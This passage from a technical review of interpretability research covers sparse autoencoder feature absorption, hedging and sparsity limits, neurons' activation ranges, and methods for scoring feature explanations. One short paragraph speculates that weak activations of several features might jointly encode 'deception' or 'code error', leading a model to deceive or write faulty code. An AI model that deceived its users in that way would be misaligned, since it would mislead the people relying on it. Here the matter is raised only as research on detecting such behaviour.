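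The result may depend on the small number of colours and shapes. With two of each there are four concepts and four pairs, but with ten of each there would be 20 concepts and 100 pairs. Each pair would be much rarer, and Anders and colleagues expect that SAEs would then recover the original concepts. An SAE might still combine two concepts in one feature if they nearly always occur together.

If a real feature combined two concepts equally, such as "red" and "circle", its top examples would show red circles. Red squares or green circles would activate it about half as strongly, unless its bias reduced their activation to zero. If they did activate it, the name "red circle" would fit the high activations but be too narrow for the lower ones.

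The sparsity penalty has a different effect when one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would have to activate both on that word. It can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. In an example from *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, a general "mammal" feature ends up meaning "mammals except pigs".

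Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and found a feature for the word "short" that also carried information about the word's first letter. A more general feature appeared to detect tokens starting with S but did not fire on "short", where the "short" feature fired instead. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction that represents "starts with S" in the model's activity. The "short" feature's overlap with this direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's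 direction.

No choice of examples could reveal that the "short" feature combines two concepts, because it never fires on one without the other. The general feature's top examples all start with S, but its label wrongly predicts that it will fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure probably underestimates the problem. It counts a case only if the general feature doesn't fire at all and a single other feature fires in its place, so it misses general features that still fire weakly. *SAEBench* (2025) adds methods for detecting this partial absorption. Partial absorption could explain some of the weak activations on relevant text that Burget complained about. The feature would fire weakly on text that fits its name perfectly because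 another feature was already representing most of the concept.

An SAE can also split a concept without such a gap. One of the same Gemma SAEs had separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise and together cover the letter.

### When an SAE has too few features

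Concepts can merge even without a sparsity penalty, because the SAE is also trained to minimize reconstruction error. If it has no feature available for a concept, it can reduce the error by adding a little of that concept to another feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this using an SAE with a single feature and data with two perpendicular concepts, each of strength 1.

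The first concept was present in a quarter of the inputs. When the second concept occurred independently of the first, the feature represented only the first. But when the second occurred only where the first did, in a fifth of those inputs, the feature also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first.

A simplified case, in which the feature's activation can only be 0 or 1, shows why. If the feature's direction represents only the first concept, it misses the second on a fifth of the inputs where the feature fires, for an average squared error of 0.2. Adding 0.2 of the second concept to the direction creates a squared error of 0.04 on the other four fifths, but cuts it on that fifth from 1 to 0.64. The average falls to 0.16, so training favours the mixture.

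The resulting proportions are close to those of Feature 3453, where sentiment has a fifth of the weight of the bridge. But in this experiment the second concept never occurs without the first, so it cannot produce weak activations by itself. Another version of the experiment loosened the correlation to make this possible, with the second concept present on 20 per cent of inputs with the first and 10 per cent of those without it. With a weak sparsity penalty, the feature again mixed the two concepts. A sparsity penalty 100 times as strong prevented this, because the penalty for firing on the second concept alone was too high.

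The reverse correlation produced a negative component. A stronger penalty did not help, because a negative component never causes extra firings. Such a feature would respond less strongly to its main concept whenever the other concept was present. This is another reason that text fitting a feature's name may activate it only weakly.

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the remaining movement was much greater with 4,096 features or fewer than in wider SAEs. It shrank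 as width increased but did not reach zero at 65,536 features.

In a separate test they added a single feature, which came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction was for "rel", an attribute that web pages often use to link to stylesheets. The two concepts are closely related, as the theory predicts. These measurements are good evidence that some mixing happens in real SAEs, but they do not show how many of a feature's weak activations mixing causes.

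Making an SAE wider is therefore only a partial remedy, because it reduces hedging but increases absorption. No practical SAE is likely to have a feature for every concept, either. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert_AIZI took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from its 1-million-feature SAE, looked for related ones in the list from its 34-million-feature SAE, and found only 7. This is weak evidence because, as a commenter replied, the lists were probably not exhaustive.

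### When too few features can be active

An SAE with enough features can still mix concepts if it allows too few features to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) treats this as a form of hedging. The paper used an SAE design in which researchers directly set the average number of active features per input.

Their smallest experiment had five concepts, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so an average of two were present at a time. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE allowed two active features on average learned all five concepts exactly. When another SAE started from that correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active features on average, training moved it away from the solution, and the features for the other four concepts each gained a component of the concept they were correlated with.

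A larger experiment had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. A trained SAE limited to 5 active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Training under that limit will therefore favor the wrong features, as will comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, which is a common way to judge them. Allowing 18 active features also caused features to mix concepts, but many remained correct, whereas the limit of 5 affected all of them.

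Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right number of active features in real models by measuring the overlap between feature directions and arbitrary inputs. Most features should be irrelevant to any given token and have an overlap near zero, but a feature that contains pieces of many concepts will overlap with many tokens. In the larger experiment with invented data, the overlap was lowest at the correct number, 11. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active per token. The SAEs also detected labelled concepts best at around 200. Many published SAEs allow fewer than 100.

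The measure is less informative when many features are active, and the right number may differ between features in the same SAE. Even so, these results suggest that trying to get rid of weak activations by making an SAE too sparse may cause the remaining features to take on parts of other concepts.

The co-author also raised the possibility that the lower activations of several features might together represent "code error" or "deception", so that the model writes faulty code or deceives when those features are active at once. Something similar happened in the five-concept experiment, where traces of one concept ended up in four features that mainly represented other concepts.

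For code errors, the co-author mentions some evidence against this. Templeton and colleagues made the model overlook a real bug by steering with the code error feature alone, which suggests that this feature represents much of the concept. But they pushed it far below zero, which might outweigh any contributions from other features. Setting the feature to zero would be a fairer test because it would leave any such contributions in place.

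## What neurons respond to in different activation ranges

Researchers can test whether a unit's weak activations differ in meaning from its strong ones by dividing its activation scale into ranges and describing each range separately. Most such studies examine neurons. Neurons are more likely than SAE features to mix unrelated concepts, so the results may overstate how much an SAE feature's meaning changes with activation strength.

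### One neuron with three descriptions

An early warning came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT, an older language model from Google. BERT's final layer summarizes a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. For a given neuron, they looked only at the ten sentences with the highest activation in each of four datasets.

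Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, including one about the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these lists could easily name the neuron, but the name would not fit the other two.

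Other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random ones. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

This can happen without any change in the neuron. Suppose its activation is between 0.8 and 0.9 on the ten strongest song questions and between 0.6 and 0.7 on the ten strongest sentences with dates. If a researcher combines the datasets, the song questions take all ten top places and the sentences with dates rank lower. In a study without the Quora questions, the sentences with dates would be the top examples.

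The real data often fit this account. For every neuron and every pair of datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activation ranges of the ten top sentences from each dataset. The ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten top sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other dataset. Where the ranges overlap, different patterns can occur at the same activation strength, so dividing the scale into ranges would not separate them.

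But these patterns may be poor evidence of what the neuron represents. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for random directions in BERT's activity 82 per cent of the time, about as often as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was in 56 of the top tens for Quora. The effect remained after the researchers removed the most unusual tenth of the Quora questions.

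They found consistent patterns more often when they used the whole activation range. They sorted each dataset into five equal groups by activation and counted how often 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 per cent of token-neuron pairs, compared with about 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but more than nine in ten of the trends found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

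### Labelling five ranges

La Rosa and colleagues, who criticized the reliance on exceptionally high activations, developed a way to label the rest. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, extends earlier work that describes a neuron with a logical formula such as "street AND NOT car". It has three steps:

1. Run a network on images in which people have outlined concepts, and record a neuron's activation at every position.
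2. Group the non-zero activations into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. Each cluster covers one stretch of the activation scale, from the lowest to the highest.
3. For each cluster, search for the formula of three concepts that best matches the positions where the activation falls in that range.

The match is the area that the range and the formula have in common, divided by the total area that either covers:

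IoU = Σ |M ∩ S| ÷ Σ |M ∪ S|

Here M is the set of positions in an image where the activation is in the range, S is the set of positions that fit the formula, and the sums run over all images. Suppose a range covers 1,000 positions, streets cover 2,000, and 600 positions are in both. Together they cover 2,400 positions, so the score is 600 ÷ 2,400, or 0.25. The label "street" is right for 60 per cent of the positions in the range, and the range includes 30 per cent of the street positions.

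Scoring every formula exactly would be slow, so La Rosa and colleagues first calculate the highest score each formula could achieve and skip those for which it is too low to be the best. In a test on 100 neurons, this reduced the number of formulas scored exactly from about 39,700 per neuron to 129, and the time from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method mainly to the last layer of a version of the image network ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. Neuron 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises, a pattern they call *progressive specialization*. Low activations typically match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more complex objects. Both often occur in the same image, with weaker activations surrounding the object that activates the neuron most strongly.

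Some of those surrounding activations could come from the measurement. A network's activation map is much coarser than the image, and the method allows enlarging it by interpolation, which creates intermediate values around every strong response. The intermediate values around a car would then cover some road or sky even if the neuron did not respond separately to either.

Neuron 368 is harder to explain this way, because its activation ranges match windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range. An earlier study found 31 per cent for the highest activations alone. The comparison is rough, since the judgements are subjective and five labels give more chances of a mismatch than one. About 15 per cent of the neurons had related labels in every range, so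 a label based on the highest activations can sometimes fit the lower ones too.

### Activations with no specific label

The lowest range usually had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few labels recurred for many neurons. To check whether these neurons detect colours, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got labels of the same kind in every range. They concluded that the method produces these labels when activations are random, and called the ranges that receive them *unspecialized*.

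In ResNet18, 93 per cent of the lowest ranges were unspecialized, compared with 37 per cent of the second ranges, 1 per cent of the third and none of the two highest. In DenseNet161, where the measured activations could also be negative, most unspecialized activations were in the middle range, around zero. So in both networks, the activations without a specific label are mostly near zero. The next ranges up can have a specific label even when they are well below the maximum, and a researcher who kept only the top range would miss them.

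The overlap scores alone would have been misleading. The lowest range averaged 0.27, three times the highest range's 0.09, because a few common colours cover a large part of almost every image. Comparing the labels with those of an untrained network was therefore essential.

The size of the labelled regions does not alone explain why labels become more general at lower activations. Colour and object regions have similar average areas in the dataset, but when La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold to include more activations, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. If size were the only cause, both should have changed in the same way.

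The available labels limit all these results, because the method can only choose from concepts that people have outlined. A range that responds to a particular kind of shadow might appear unspecialized if nobody had outlined shadows. La Rosa and colleagues found similar general patterns with a second set of labelled images and with other image networks, but they acknowledge that the particular labels depend on the dataset.

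### Masking one range at a time

A label for a range does not show that the network uses the activations in it. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by masking the activations in one range and counting how often the network's prediction changed:

| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest range | 9.7% |
| Second range | 12.9% |
| Third range | 12.3% |
| Fourth range | 11.6% |
| Highest range | 13.8% |
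| Top 0.5 per cent of all activations | 12.9% |

The network does not rely only on its highest activations. Masking even the lowest range, which rarely has a specific label, affects nearly one prediction in ten. These activations may help the network in a way the available concepts cannot describe, or masking so many at once may simply disrupt it.

The top 0.5 per cent is one position in 200, and the second range probably covers many more. Masking the top range had as much effect as masking the whole second range, so each activation in the second range probably matters much less on average. This fits the view that a single strong activation matters more than a single weak one, but it also suggests that weak activations together have a substantial effect. Linear explanations, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, offer another way to estimate how much the weaker part of the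 range contributes.

### Ranges for topics in language models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead started with texts whose topic they already knew and examined what activations each topic produced. Their models included BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, and their datasets included news stories on four topics (AG-News), sentences expressing six emotions, and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBPedia).

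As in the earlier BERT study, a "neuron" here is one number in the vector that a layer produces. These numbers can be negative, so a low value does not mean a weak response the way it does for an SAE feature.

For a given neuron and topic, the activations form a distribution close to a bell curve. Haider and colleagues calculate its mean μ and standard deviation σ and assign this range to the topic:

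[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If a neuron's activations on business news have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, its business range is 2 to 6. If those activations followed an exact bell curve, nearly 99 per cent of them would fall in this range.

For example, texts near the middle of the science and technology range of Llama's neuron 1525 are about microprocessors. Near the upper end, technology stories involve business matters such as subscription plans. Near the lower end, Haider and colleagues see a shift towards world news and sport, but the evidence for it is thin. One of the "sport" examples is a science story about genetically altered mice that could run for hours. A language model picked out the themes, and it had access to the list of topics and where in the range the texts came from.

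The abstract calls the overlap between topics minimal, but the paper's measurements vary widely. For BERT on the encyclopedia entries, 86 per cent of the comparisons between categories showed less than 25 per cent overlap. For Llama on the emotions, only 4 per cent did, and 42 per cent showed more than 75 per cent overlap. Haider and colleagues accept that their ranges cannot fully separate the concepts in a neuron. In GPT-2, topics overlapped heavily in the early layers and started to separate around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

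Wide ranges also include many activations from other topics. If two topics have bell curves of the same width, with means two standard deviations apart, about 69 per cent of the second topic's activations fall in the first topic's range. With means three standard deviations apart, 31 per cent do.

### Removing a range or a whole neuron

To test whether the model depends on these ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make it fail on one topic without affecting the others. They selected the 30 per cent of neurons in Llama, and the 50 per cent in GPT-2 and BERT, with the largest average activation on the topic, ignoring the sign. They then set these neurons to zero, either on every text or only when the activation was in the topic's range. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

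| Model and dataset | Target topic, whole neurons | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Removing only the range damaged performance on the target topic about as much as removing whole neurons did, and generally did less damage on the other topics. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Removing whole neurons for the news topics raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.0 to 12.8, while removing ranges raised it only to 8.0. In BERT, however, neither method reduced accuracy on the other topics. In GPT-2 on the news stories, removing ranges reduced the model's confidence on the other topics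 by 22 points, compared with 16 for removing whole neurons.

Some of this advantage follows from the design. The range contains nearly all of the target topic's activations, so both methods change texts on that topic almost identically. On other texts, the range method sets fewer activations to zero, which would usually do less damage. Setting equal numbers of activations to zero with both methods would better test whether the choice of range matters.

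Haider and colleagues found stronger support in a further experiment on GPT-2, in which they gradually widened the range for news topics. Widening it beyond 2.4 standard deviations from the mean hardly reduced accuracy on the target topic any further, but beyond 2.7, accuracy on the other topics began to fall. Activations outside the range therefore seem to matter mainly for the other topics.

Even so, the model may not use each range as a separate concept. A neuron might represent a single quantity, such as how technical a text is, with sports stories low on the scale, business stories in the middle and computing stories at the top. The topics would then have different distributions, and removing one topic's range would affect that topic most, but later layers could still be using the same quantity throughout. To test this, researchers could move the activation from one topic's range to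 another's while keeping the text the same, and see whether the model's answer changes to the second topic.

The choice of layer also makes separate distributions more likely. The main experiments used the second-to-last layer, where the model is close to producing its answer, and the concepts were the possible answers. Distributions for other concepts might overlap much more.

### SAE features by range

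Comparable work on SAE features is harder to find, and two recent examples are small. Haider and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each DBPedia category, they removed 81 features from the smaller SAE or 59 from the larger one, again either completely or only within the category's range. In the larger SAE, complete removal reduced accuracy on the other categories by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2, compared with 9.8 points and 0.3 when they removed only the ranges.

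The two conditions differ only in the activations outside the category's range, so those activations must account for most of the rise in perplexity. This is evidence that the features also help predict ordinary text when their activations fall outside that range. It does not show what these activations represent, or whether they fall below or above the range.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more direct view of one feature, in a model that sorts news stories by topic. The feature activates most strongly on stories about nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, the five examples concern troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported by Israeli media, a threat from Pakistan, autonomous states and a prime minister's return to politics. The description "nuclear weapons" fits none of these, but the model classified all of them as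 world news, as it did the five strongest examples. The feature may therefore respond to international affairs in general and most strongly to nuclear weapons, much as neuron 455 responds to streets. Five examples per range from one feature are too few to establish this, or to show how many other features behave the same way.

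## Whether explanations predict low activations

Five examples from an activation range can suggest what a feature responds to in that range, but an explanation that fits them may not fit the next five. To test an explanation, researchers give it to a person or a language model that has not seen the feature's activations on the test inputs. This scorer predicts from the explanation alone how the feature will respond, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real activations. The result depends heavily on which inputs the researchers choose.

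### Two ways to score a prediction

In *simulation scoring*, which OpenAI introduced with its 2023 study of GPT-2, the scorer estimates how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the real activations:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) ÷ (n σₐ σₚ)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, σₐ and σₚ are their standard deviations, and n is the number of tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions increase exactly linearly with the activations, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Because the formula multiplies deviations from the average, failing to predict an activation of 10 lowers the score much more than failing to predict one of 2.

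In *detection scoring*, the scorer only says whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer an explanation and five shuffled excerpts at a time, and the score is the share of correct answers. The feature is inactive in half of the excerpts, so guessing gives about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues also use a variant called fuzzing, in which they mark some tokens in each excerpt and the scorer says whether the feature is active on them.

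Yes-or-no answers are cheaper to collect. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, costs about $590 for detection and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The saving makes it practical to test each explanation on excerpts from a wider range of activation strengths. They also argue that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of what matters about an SAE feature, since the feature is inactive on almost all text.

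Detection gives weak and strong activations equal weight, while simulation gives weak ones much less. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much weak activations should count, as does choosing between a simple count of activations and an activation-weighted share. The scores can also differ for other reasons. An explanation describing web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could not tell which part of an address would activate the feature. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was 0.44.

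### How a test can miss weak activations

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and 2 on texts about other landmarks. Its explanation is "the Golden Gate Bridge", and the scorer follows this perfectly, predicting 10 for the bridge and 0 for everything else. With one activation per text, the scores are:

| Test set | Correlation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
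| 5 bridge texts, 5 silent texts | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 bridge texts, 45 landmark texts, 50 silent texts | 0.90 | 55% |
| 45 landmark texts, 45 silent texts | undefined | 50% |

The explanation gets perfect scores on the first test set, which contains nothing between the strongest activations and zero. On the second, it fails for 45 of the 50 texts that activate the feature, and detection accuracy drops almost to the level of guessing. The correlation is still 0.90 because the five bridge texts account for most of the variation in activation. On weak activations alone, the explanation is useless. (The correlation is undefined there because the scorer always predicts 0.)

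Researchers often test explanations on a mixture of top examples and random texts, but a few random texts are unlikely to include weak activations. If other landmarks appear in 1 per cent of texts, five random texts have about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one. The other 95 per cent of the time, the test is as uninformative as the one in the first row of the table.

### A stricter test of OpenAI's explanations

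In 2023, OpenAI scored each neuron's explanation on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation.

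On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fitted its explanation (sensitivity), and the explanation fitted 50 per cent of the passages that activated the neuron (specificity). Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively, because, like Paulo and colleagues, they treat the explanation as a test for activation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

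The explanations had a combined score for precision and recall of 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. But a neuron's original score didn't predict how well its explanation did on the new test. The correlation between the two was −0.1, partly because all 300 original scores were between 0.8 and 1, so they varied little.

This test counted any activation above zero, so it included the weak activations that a top-and-random test usually leaves out. Including them may explain why half of the activating passages did not fit the explanations. But the averages combine weak and strong activations, so some of the mismatches may have been at high activation.

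In a hypothetical example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" can still get a perfect score. The test would reveal the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent. This explanation is too broad and "the Golden Gate Bridge" was too narrow, but a top-and-random test is likely to miss both errors.

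Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses for the concept. For example, GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a set of neurons represents the year, then replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, and it did better only for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked much better, so the model did have useful neurons that the explanations failed to identify. Even this method had to change hundreds of neurons to have the effect, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

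### Explaining a feature from its whole range

If explanations fail at low activation because they come from top examples, using weaker examples should improve them. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They scored each explanation on 100 excerpts that don't activate the feature and 100 that do, ten from each decile of activation strength. The table gives median scores. The embedding score measures how well a small language model can separate the two kinds of excerpts by their similarity to the explanation.

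| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each strength group | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (explanation of a random feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling examples from the whole activation range improved fuzzing scores by three or four points and detection scores by two, but embedding scores were best with top examples. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. With top examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83.

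Explanations from top examples did worst on weak activations, where the gap between them and explanations from the whole range was larger than in the overall scores. Explanations from the whole range also lost accuracy there, but less sharply, so showing the explaining model weaker examples reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Half of the test excerpts do not activate the feature, so a scorer can miss many activations and still score fairly well. For example, if it correctly rules out 95 per cent of the non-activating excerpts, an overall detection score of 0.74 means that it recognises only 53 per cent of the activating ones. Most of the activations it misses could be weak.

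The effect on a single feature can be much larger than the difference between the medians. For the feature that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", the explanation from top examples scored 0.74 on detection and the one from the whole range scored 0.93. But for the food feature, the explanation from top examples scored 0.89 and the vague one from the whole range scored 0.54.

The food feature's overall score of 0.89 means that the scorer recognised at least 78 per cent of the activating excerpts, even if it ruled out every silent one. If the activating excerpts came equally from all ten strength groups, as in the main comparison, most were well below the maximum, so the pattern from the top examples continued into lower activations.

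A better explainer may not help much. On 100 features, explanations by people and by Llama both had a median detection score of 0.74, and those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 improved detection by three points, and 60 examples did no better than 40. A short description may be unable to capture everything that activates some of these features.

### Narrow and broad explanations

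A broader explanation can cover more weak activations, but it will also fit more texts that don't activate the feature. Because these texts are so common, even a small error rate on them produces many wrong predictions.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 out of a million texts. A narrow explanation fits 30 per cent of the 1,000 and 0.01 per cent of the rest. A broad explanation fits 90 per cent of the 1,000 and 1 per cent of the rest.

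| | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with equal numbers of active and silent texts | 65% | 94.5% |
| Active texts it fits, per million texts | 300 | 900 |
| Silent texts it fits, per million texts | 100 | 9,990 |
| Share of its predictions of activity that are correct | 75% | 8% |

The broad explanation scores much higher on the balanced test, but when it predicts that the feature will be active in ordinary text, it is wrong more than nine times out of ten. The narrow explanation is therefore better for predicting when the feature will activate, even though it misses 70 per cent of the activations. The broad one is still more useful for learning every kind of text that might activate the feature.

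Testing explanations on harder examples of text that doesn't activate the feature would expose the overly broad ones. EleutherAI points out that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision, because most have nothing to do with the feature. If an explanation describes a word in a particular context, a useful counterexample would contain the same word in another context, but a random sample will rarely include one. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions. They cite earlier findings that many current explanations cannot distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

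Vague wording makes the trade-off harder to judge. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's neuron explanations contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues give the example of "mentions of pizza and related food items". If that neuron responds weakly to pasta, a lenient scorer could count the explanation as correct and a strict one could count it as wrong. Similarly, "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on 1975. Such explanations may seem to cover low activations mainly because it is unclear what would count against them.

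### Checking the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether common scores can detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad. The researchers started with a concept that describes a unit well and a dataset labeled for where the concept is present. They then either removed half of the labels at random, making the concept too narrow, or doubled their number by adding labels at random, making it too broad. Either change should lower the score.

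They tried this with 18 scores on neurons and other units from image and language models. The table shows how often four of the scores fell by more than a very small amount.

| Score | After removing half the labels | After doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on a uniform sample | 99% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Share of top examples that fit the concept | 99% | 0% |

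Correlation was reliable on a uniform sample but not on top and random examples, which supports Huang and colleagues' criticism of OpenAI's scores. The last row is a common procedure in which people look at a unit's top examples and say whether the label fits. It cannot detect an overly broad label, because "animal" would fit every top example of a unit that responds only to dogs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and silent inputs, so it is essentially what detection scoring measures when half of the excerpts are silent. It often misses an overly broad label for the reason shown in the previous table.

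AUC, which measures how well a score ranks one group above another, also did poorly when the concept was too broad. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a close variant of AUC to score people's judgements about units in image models. The scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the overlap score used in Network Dissection, and F1, which combines precision and recall.

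Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. A score can pass and still miss errors at low activations. The test removes labels at random, so some of the strongest activations lose their label and the correlation drops. An explanation based on top examples is more likely to be wrong only about weak activations. In the landmark example, the correlation was still 0.90 when the explanation failed on nine tenths of the activating texts. A test for this problem would remove labels only from weakly activating inputs, or report the score separately for each activation range.

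### Texts that ought to activate a feature

Predictions can fail because an explanation is inaccurate, but also because a feature responds inconsistently to very similar texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* investigated this inconsistency without using explanations. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts modeled on 15 activating excerpts, and the researchers checked whether the feature was active on the new texts.

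The test covered 2,061 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new texts, even though those texts resembled the features' own examples. These 82 include 23 that were active on no more than a fifth of the texts.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They looked at 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it. Poor imitations can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

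The failures may be more common in the SAE as a whole than among the features tested. The study excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples or that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. Only about a fifth of the sampled features remained. In other SAEs for the same model, average sensitivity fell as the number of features increased.

Ten of the 15 excerpts were top examples, and the method for choosing the other five also favoured strong activations. These results therefore concern texts like those that activate the feature strongly, and do not show what its weak activations have in common. But they do set a limit on explanations. If a feature responds to only one of two texts that people cannot tell apart, no description in ordinary words will correctly predict its activation on both.

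### Several descriptions for one feature

A feature that responds to several unrelated things may need several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that gives each feature five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent by average activation, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

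One GPT-2 neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning received descriptions including "quantities", "personal experiences" and "indefinite articles". These all came from strong activations, so a neuron can respond to several concepts even at high activation.

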